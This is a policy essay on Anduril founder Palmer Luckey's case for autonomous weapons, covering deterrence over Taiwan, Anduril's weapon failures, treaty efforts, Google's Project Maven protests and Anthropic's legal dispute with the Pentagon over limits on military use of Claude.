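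The Iran war fits the premise badly. The United States and Israel attacked in February 2026, and Iran's leaders can hardly have expected to defeat them in battle. The premise could still hold if mere survival counts as an Iranian victory, but then it predicts very little. The war also shows that military superiority doesn't stop the stronger side from starting a war. Three weeks into the war, Luckey argued in Axios' *U.S. lacks the "will" for Iran ground war, Anduril's Luckey says* that Americans no longer had the will for a ground campaign. That reluctance restrains presidents, and weapons that put few Americans at risk weaken the restraint.

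Fearon also showed how shifts in power can cause war even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose they agree that China would have a 50% chance of taking Taiwan today but only 20% once the new drones arrive, and that each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. Fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to China. Later, the most that Taiwan and its allies would concede is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. They could promise more, but nothing would make them keep the promise once they were stronger. So if China cares mostly about the long run, it attacks now.

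Luckey ended his talk by promising to prevent "a repeat of Pearl Harbor", but that example weakens his case for deterrence. In 1940 Congress ordered a naval expansion that would leave Japan far behind within a few years, and in 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil. Several Japanese leaders, including Admiral Yamamoto, doubted that Japan could win a long war. Japan attacked partly because its chances were getting worse.

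This is an argument for building quickly and deploying defensive weapons early, more than for not building. If the United States did nothing, the balance would keep shifting towards China, which could then wait and demand more. Still, a ten-year build-up leaves a long period of danger, and the United States has yet to deliver about $32 billion of weapons that Taiwan has already ordered, including Anduril's Altius drones.

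Weapons are also only part of what China's leaders would consider. Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won’t undercut deterrence of China* (2026) lists the difficulty of landing an army under fire, recent purges of Chinese officers, the danger of nuclear war, and whether Xi Jinping is optimistic about the future balance of power. It concludes that the missile shortage is serious but very unlikely to make deterrence fail. If so, the eight days matter less than Luckey suggests, and the drones that would fix the shortage might too.

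### Arms races, accidents and spread

In 2015, thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter warning against starting an arms race in autonomous weapons, which they thought would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Luckey replies that authoritarian governments will build such weapons anyway and won't share American scruples. He may well be right about China, but Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States.

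A more awkward objection for an American advocate is that China starts well ahead in a race to mass-produce cheap machines. Luckey himself told the Hoover Institution's interviewer that China gets about ten times as much for its money in developing products. The best reply is that the two sides need different things. China has to carry an army across the Taiwan Strait in large ships that take years to build, and the defenders only have to sink them.

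The interviewer also asked Luckey about Henry Kissinger's warning that nobody can tell what will happen when AI fighters from both sides meet. Luckey answered that he could build software that responds in exactly the same way every time, and that Kissinger was probably thinking of chatbots. This is a good answer for a single aircraft, but Kissinger's warning was about how opposing aircraft would interact. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon each used a fixed rule based on the other's price, and together they drove the price of a textbook about flies above $23 million. Anyone who knew both rules could have predicted what the programs would do, but opposing air forces won't show each other the rules their software follows.

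*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND Corporation, 2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. One game is weak evidence, and a real incident suggests that unmanned systems can also help limit escalation. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would probably have found it harder to call off the strike if a pilot had died.

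Armed groups are a separate worry, since cheap production helps them too. Anduril's chief strategy officer, Brose (2024), in *Opening Statement of Christian Brose*, told Congress that the company could make nearly 90% of its products from commercially available components. He meant this as a strength, which it is for supplying an army. Luckey could fairly answer that the Islamic State was dropping grenades from shop-bought quadcopters before Anduril existed. But such groups mostly lack software that finds targets without a pilot, and stolen software costs almost nothing to copy.

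### Do the weapons work?

A weapon deters only if the enemy believes it works. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises a series of failures that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025. More than a dozen drone boats running Lattice had stopped during a Navy exercise in May, and sailors spent the night towing them to shore. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces a passage in which four of the sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless somebody corrected the software's configuration. In other failures, a mechanical fault damaged the engine of a Fury jet before a flight test, and an interceptor crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire.

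Within a day, Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* added that an Altius had fallen 8,000 feet to the ground in an Air Force test that month, and that a second had spiralled down soon after. The Pentagon announced another Altius purchase, worth up to $50 million, on the day of the test.

Anduril replied that it fails "a lot" because it tests a lot. Luckey argued that the boats had correctly stopped after a faulty command and that the fire had covered 0.0002% of the test site, according to TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025). If both fire figures are right, the site covers 11 million acres, more than a sixth of Oregon's area, so he may have been counting airspace. In *Anduril CEO* (Albergotti, 2025), Brian Schimpf blamed older contractors for "fighting dirty".

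Most of this defence is reasonable. Crashes in development tests are weak evidence about the finished product, and a boat that stops is better than one that carries on. The record in Ukraine is more troubling, because jamming is one of Luckey's main reasons for wanting autonomy. Anduril sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones there early in the war, and Russian jamming defeated many of them. RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* recounts that Ukraine's security service stopped using the Altius in 2024 because it often lost contact and missed its targets. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* describes the company's reply in detail. Anduril admitted that both models had struggled, in conditions that cut many drones' hit rates to 10 or 15%. At that rate an army needs seven to ten drones for each hit, which reduces the savings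 from using cheap drones.

Anduril redesigned the Ghost and says the new model met its standards in Ukraine. Luckey claims Altius drones have destroyed hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Russian targets. Britain's defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with a later batch. But Ukraine's armed forces won't comment, and Ukrainian companies made 96% of the million drones that reached the front in 2024. The war is strong evidence for Luckey's view that cheap drones matter, but much weaker evidence that Anduril makes good ones.

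The Iran war has added little evidence so far. In March 2026 Luckey declined to tell Axios what Anduril had deployed, but promised to explain what had worked and what hadn't once things settled down. In May he said the company had more people in the Middle East than before the fighting. Neither statement is enough to judge Anduril's weapons. The LUCAS, a cheap American drone that was used in the war, comes from another company.

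### The treaty alternative

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots would rather restrain all sides by treaty. It proposes a ban on weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control. The ban would probably still allow Luckey's Taiwan force to use drones that attack warships in a defined stretch of sea. It would prohibit the "robotic sentries" in his second story if they chose whom to shoot. It is unclear whether it would allow a submarine that hunted ships for months without contact with its operators.

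Cheating is the main difficulty, because a government could sign the treaty and secretly keep the software. Supporters can point to the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which has held up well without inspections. But armies never wanted those lasers nearly as much as they want drones.

Luckey's claim that adversaries promote restrictions at the United Nations to hold the West back doesn't match how they vote. In December 2023 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted for it, Russia voted against and China abstained. In 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting no, and China abstained again. China's diplomacy gives his claim some support. Since 2018 China has favoured banning fully autonomous weapons but has defined them so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. Russia, however, has openly obstructed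 the rules it would promote if Luckey were right.

Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text. The conference did not decide whether the rules will be binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

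The Pentagon is moving faster than the diplomats. For 2027 it asked Congress to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The group develops and buys uncrewed systems, and its requested budget is more than 240 times the previous one and 25 times Anduril's 2025 revenue. At a hearing, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that the directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran.

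The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command. Trevithick (2026), in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, describes it as a way to advance robotic and autonomous capabilities across the armed services. The target in an internal memo of 30 November is for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, about a year before the experts in Geneva are due to finish their text.

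## Should technology companies work with the military?

The Pentagon can't build the force it is planning without commercial software engineers, many of whom took jobs at companies that don't make weapons. Luckey thinks those companies ought to help. The modern dispute began with a contract that Google signed in 2017.

### Google and Project Maven

American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google helped build the Project Maven software, which flagged objects in the footage for a person to look at. Google's managers told staff that the software wouldn't fly drones or launch weapons.

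In 2018 roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the work and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. They began their letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, by stating that Google should not be in the business of war. They asked him to cancel the project and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". They argued that the managers' assurance covered only a few direct uses, and that once the military had the software it could easily use it to help with the others. They also said Google would lose its users' trust and its ability to recruit talented people, and that it depended on both. They didn't accept similar work by Microsoft and Amazon as an excuse, because Google couldn't hand its moral responsibility to somebody else.

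The employees' first reason has held up well, because Maven grew into the targeting platform that American forces used in Iran. But Google had left the project long before then, and its departure didn't stop Maven from developing as the employees had predicted.

Some staff went further than signing. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine engineers had refused to build an "air gap", which isolates computers from outside networks and which Google needed to win classified contracts.

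Google let the Maven contract expire in March 2019. In 2018 it had published AI principles promising not to pursue weapons, or surveillance that violated international norms. Pichai wrote at the time that Google would keep working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Later that year the company withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. The Maven contract was worth only a few million dollars, although The Intercept published emails in which Google staff hoped this kind of work would eventually bring in $250 million a year.

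### Does refusing help China?

In August 2018, Luckey and Trae Stephens answered the protesters in a *Washington Post* article titled *Silicon Valley should stop ostracizing the military*. They argued that the world is more peaceful when the United States leads in technologies such as AI, and that authoritarian rivals would gain if American companies refused to help it lead. They concluded that engineers who wanted peace should work with the military. In a post announcing the article, Luckey wrote that getting smart on national security would often "mean picking sides".

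A company's refusal helps China only if it leaves the United States with worse technology, or with the same technology later. That probably didn't happen to any great extent with Maven, because Palantir took over the work. The Intercept reported in March 2019 that Anduril had also begun work on the project in 2018, around the time the article appeared. This doesn't refute the argument, and one could say that Luckey was acting on it. But the public didn't know that he had a commercial interest in the project Google's staff were protesting against.

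Google is easy to replace, which weakens an argument on each side. If another company will do the same work, refusing does little to damage national security or to prevent the harm that worried the protesters. The employees' point about responsibility remains, because a person can reasonably decline to help with something that will happen anyway.

A company's refusal to work with the military matters more when there are few other suppliers. Many companies could have trained software to spot trucks in 2018, but only a handful can build a leading AI model today. Even so, when the Pentagon broke with one of them in February 2026, a competitor signed a deal within hours. Switching still took time, since the Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using the old supplier's models and then offered senior leaders extensions.

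### A vocal minority, and the Chinese market

At Web Summit, a technology conference, Luckey called the protesting workers a "vocal minority" and said that their employers used them as a scapegoat while protecting business in China.

He is right about the numbers. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in early 2018, so the 4,000 signatories made up less than 5% of them. A small survey of American AI professionals, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in 2020, also supports him. About a quarter of the respondents felt negative about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, and the rest were positive or neutral. But signing a letter to their chief executive carried some risk, so probably many more employees agreed with the letter than signed it. An objection of conscience also doesn't need a majority, and the twelve employees who resigned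 were withholding only their own labour.

Luckey expanded on the second claim at a *Fortune* conference in July 2022. *Why Anduril's Palmer Luckey thinks Google and Apple refuse to work with the Pentagon* (Meyer and Murray, 2022) quotes him as calling the companies' ideological reasons "a smoke screen". He said the companies refuse because nobody wants to lose access to Chinese customers and capital.

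Google's behaviour in 2018 gives him some support. While leaving Maven, it was secretly developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that it later abandoned. A company with moral objections to helping the Pentagon should have objected to that as well. But more than a thousand Google employees signed a letter against Dragonfly too, which suggests that the workers' objections, at least, were sincere.

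The China theory is a poor general explanation. Luckey himself noted at the conference that Microsoft worked with the Pentagon, and Microsoft had been selling software in China for decades. Five months later Google, along with Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. The theory is an even poorer explanation of the next refusal, because the company that refused had barred Chinese-controlled firms from using its products in 2025.

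### Anthropic's two limits

That company was Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Former OpenAI employees founded it with an emphasis on safety. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two bans.

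Judge Rita Lin set out Anthropic's reasons for limiting military use of Claude in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law wasn't written to address. His limit on weapons was therefore mainly a judgment about what Claude could currently do, unlike the objection that no machine should ever decide to kill. He also accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

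On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would either label the company a "supply-chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

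Luckey backed the Pentagon against Anthropic. In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic*, he says he would have reacted even more strongly. He had at least an indirect interest, since in 2024 Anduril had announced a partnership with OpenAI, the Anthropic competitor that signed a Pentagon deal hours after the break.

Courts have disagreed about the label, partly because the Pentagon imposed it under two laws. On 27 August Lin set aside the designation under the older, narrower law, which concerns sabotage and subversion by an adversary. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She also noted that on 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

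A month later, on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, a 2018 procurement statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions at length. The majority held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work for the government, whatever their motives. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that Congress had meant deception and subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would face the same threat.

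Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Its lawyers argue that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree to the request, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The second label stands until the court agrees to rehear the case.

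The dispute also drew in people who are hard to describe as a vocal minority of programmers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists more than a dozen outside briefs supporting Anthropic at the appeals court and one supporting the Pentagon. Employees of Google and OpenAI filed one of the briefs for Anthropic, and former secretaries of the armed services filed another.

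### Who should set the limits?

Luckey's main argument in 2026 was about democracy. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) reports him saying that anyone who wants a defence company to go beyond the law in choosing whom it works with really wants a "corporatocracy". If Silicon Valley could withhold technology whenever it disliked a policy, he argued, its executives would have more power over foreign policy than the president, even though voters can remove only the president.

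He added a practical objection in the Axios interview. If five suppliers each set their own limits, military planners would have to check every operation and every tool against five sets of rules. This is a serious problem, and some evidence from the lawsuit supports him. Michael testified in a written declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. An officer in the middle of an attack can't wait for that permission.

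Luckey then conceded much of the argument when he told Axios that somebody could probably have got "something equivalent" to Anthropic's policies by discussing them in the right way and not annoying the wrong people. OpenAI says it got such terms, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If the Pentagon can accept those limits from a more tactful company, then a supplier that sets limits isn't usurping the government. The dispute would instead be about how Anthropic negotiated, and perhaps about who has the final say when a contract is unclear.

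Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, defends a more careful version of Luckey's position. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business". But he objects when a supplier that the military already depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product, since commanders then can't be certain what they will be able to do. Lin, who ruled the other way, agreed that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers. Both would let a company refuse military work and let the Pentagon buy elsewhere. Their fairly narrow disagreement is over what the Pentagon may do to a company beyond that.

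Thayer's version doesn't condemn Google's 2018 decision to let a contract end, but Luckey's does, because he used Google as his example of executives taking power from the president. His criticism is hard to reconcile with an earlier CNBC interview in which he reportedly supported a company's right to refuse military work. He could hold both positions by saying that companies may stay out of defence altogether but must follow the government's lead once they take on defence work, and his 2026 remarks did refer to "a defense company". But Google would then have done nothing wrong by leaving.

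Critics also think that "lawful" is too low a standard, particularly for autonomous weapons. The main American restraint on such weapons is the Pentagon's own directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. A company that accepts "all lawful uses" is therefore agreeing in advance to whatever rules its customer later sets for itself. Luckey would probably answer that people who dislike the rules should persuade Congress to pass better ones. I think most critics would agree that Congress should, but an engineer has to decide this year whether to do the work, and a law may take much longer.

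### The second Google letter

By 2026 Google had reversed most of what its employees won in 2018. In February 2025 it deleted the promise about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs its research laboratory Google DeepMind, co-wrote a blog post that justified the change by citing a global competition for leadership in AI. Luckey and Stephens had made a similar argument in the *Washington Post*. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a platform that offered Google's Gemini chatbot to all its staff, and in March 2026 Google added AI agents for unclassified office work. It then began negotiating over classified work, reportedly on "all lawful uses" terms.

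More than 580 employees wrote to Pichai asking him to refuse. The Next Web reports that they included over 20 directors and vice presidents, and senior DeepMind researchers. Their central argument was more technical than the one in 2018. The Pentagon runs classified systems on networks cut off from the outside, so Google couldn't see what anyone did with its models. The company would have to take the Pentagon's word that it was keeping to any limits in the contract. The employees concluded that the only way to be sure of avoiding harmful uses was to reject all classified work.

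The evidence in the Anthropic case supports them. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its two written limits. This is a problem for anyone who relies on such limits, including OpenAI. It also weakens the charge that Anthropic had seized a veto over military operations, since a company can't block a use that it doesn't know about. The appeals court answered that Anthropic still shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Written limits still have some value, because they give officials inside the Pentagon grounds to object and the company grounds to complain if a violation becomes public.

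The employees who protested in 2026 had much less leverage than those who protested in 2018. There were about a seventh as many of them, and the company had more than doubled in size. They were asking Google to stay out of a market worth billions, whereas the 2018 employees had asked it to give up a contract worth a few million dollars. Google could also see what had happened to Anthropic. Protest had become riskier for individuals too. Google fired dozens of employees in 2024 after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and a third of the 2026 letter's signers asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation.

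Opinion in the industry had probably also shifted. Luckey told the *Fortune* audience in 2022 that after Russia invaded Ukraine, people who had called him evil for working in defence had told him they were wrong.

### Luckey's own influence

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth named Luckey, Elon Musk and former House Speaker Newt Gingrich as co-directors of Project Meridian, a study of the technology the US military will need for future wars. They have 120 days, until 28 January 2027, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Project Meridian* that the Pentagon will publish their findings with a classified annex. Hegseth's memo lists artificial intelligence, autonomy and robotics, all of which Anduril sells, among the fields that matter most.

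Turse (2026) argues in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* that the project puts weapons merchants in charge of planning the military's future and creates "innumerable conflicts of interest". For example, if the study recommends large numbers of cheap autonomous aircraft, Anduril stands to gain whether or not the recommendation is right. Luckey may sincerely believe it, since he has said much the same for years, but an outsider can't tell how much his shareholding influences his judgment.

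There is still a reasonable case for asking Luckey. People who build these machines know things about them that officials don't, and the Pentagon has long taken advice from industry. Hegseth said the project wouldn't develop new strategies or policies, and a team of academic, policy and industry experts will support the directors. The usual safeguards are that advisers disclose their interests and stay out of decisions that affect their own companies. It is unclear whether either applies here. The memo that set up the project is four paragraphs long, and any answer to the charge from Luckey or the Pentagon has had little publicity.

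The appointment is hard to reconcile with what Luckey said about corporate power in March. He could reply that an elected government chose him and can ignore his advice, but the government had also chosen Anthropic and could have avoided its terms by buying from someone else. A weapons company's founder who helps decide what the country should buy has more influence over how it fights than a chief executive who declines to sell one product for two purposes.
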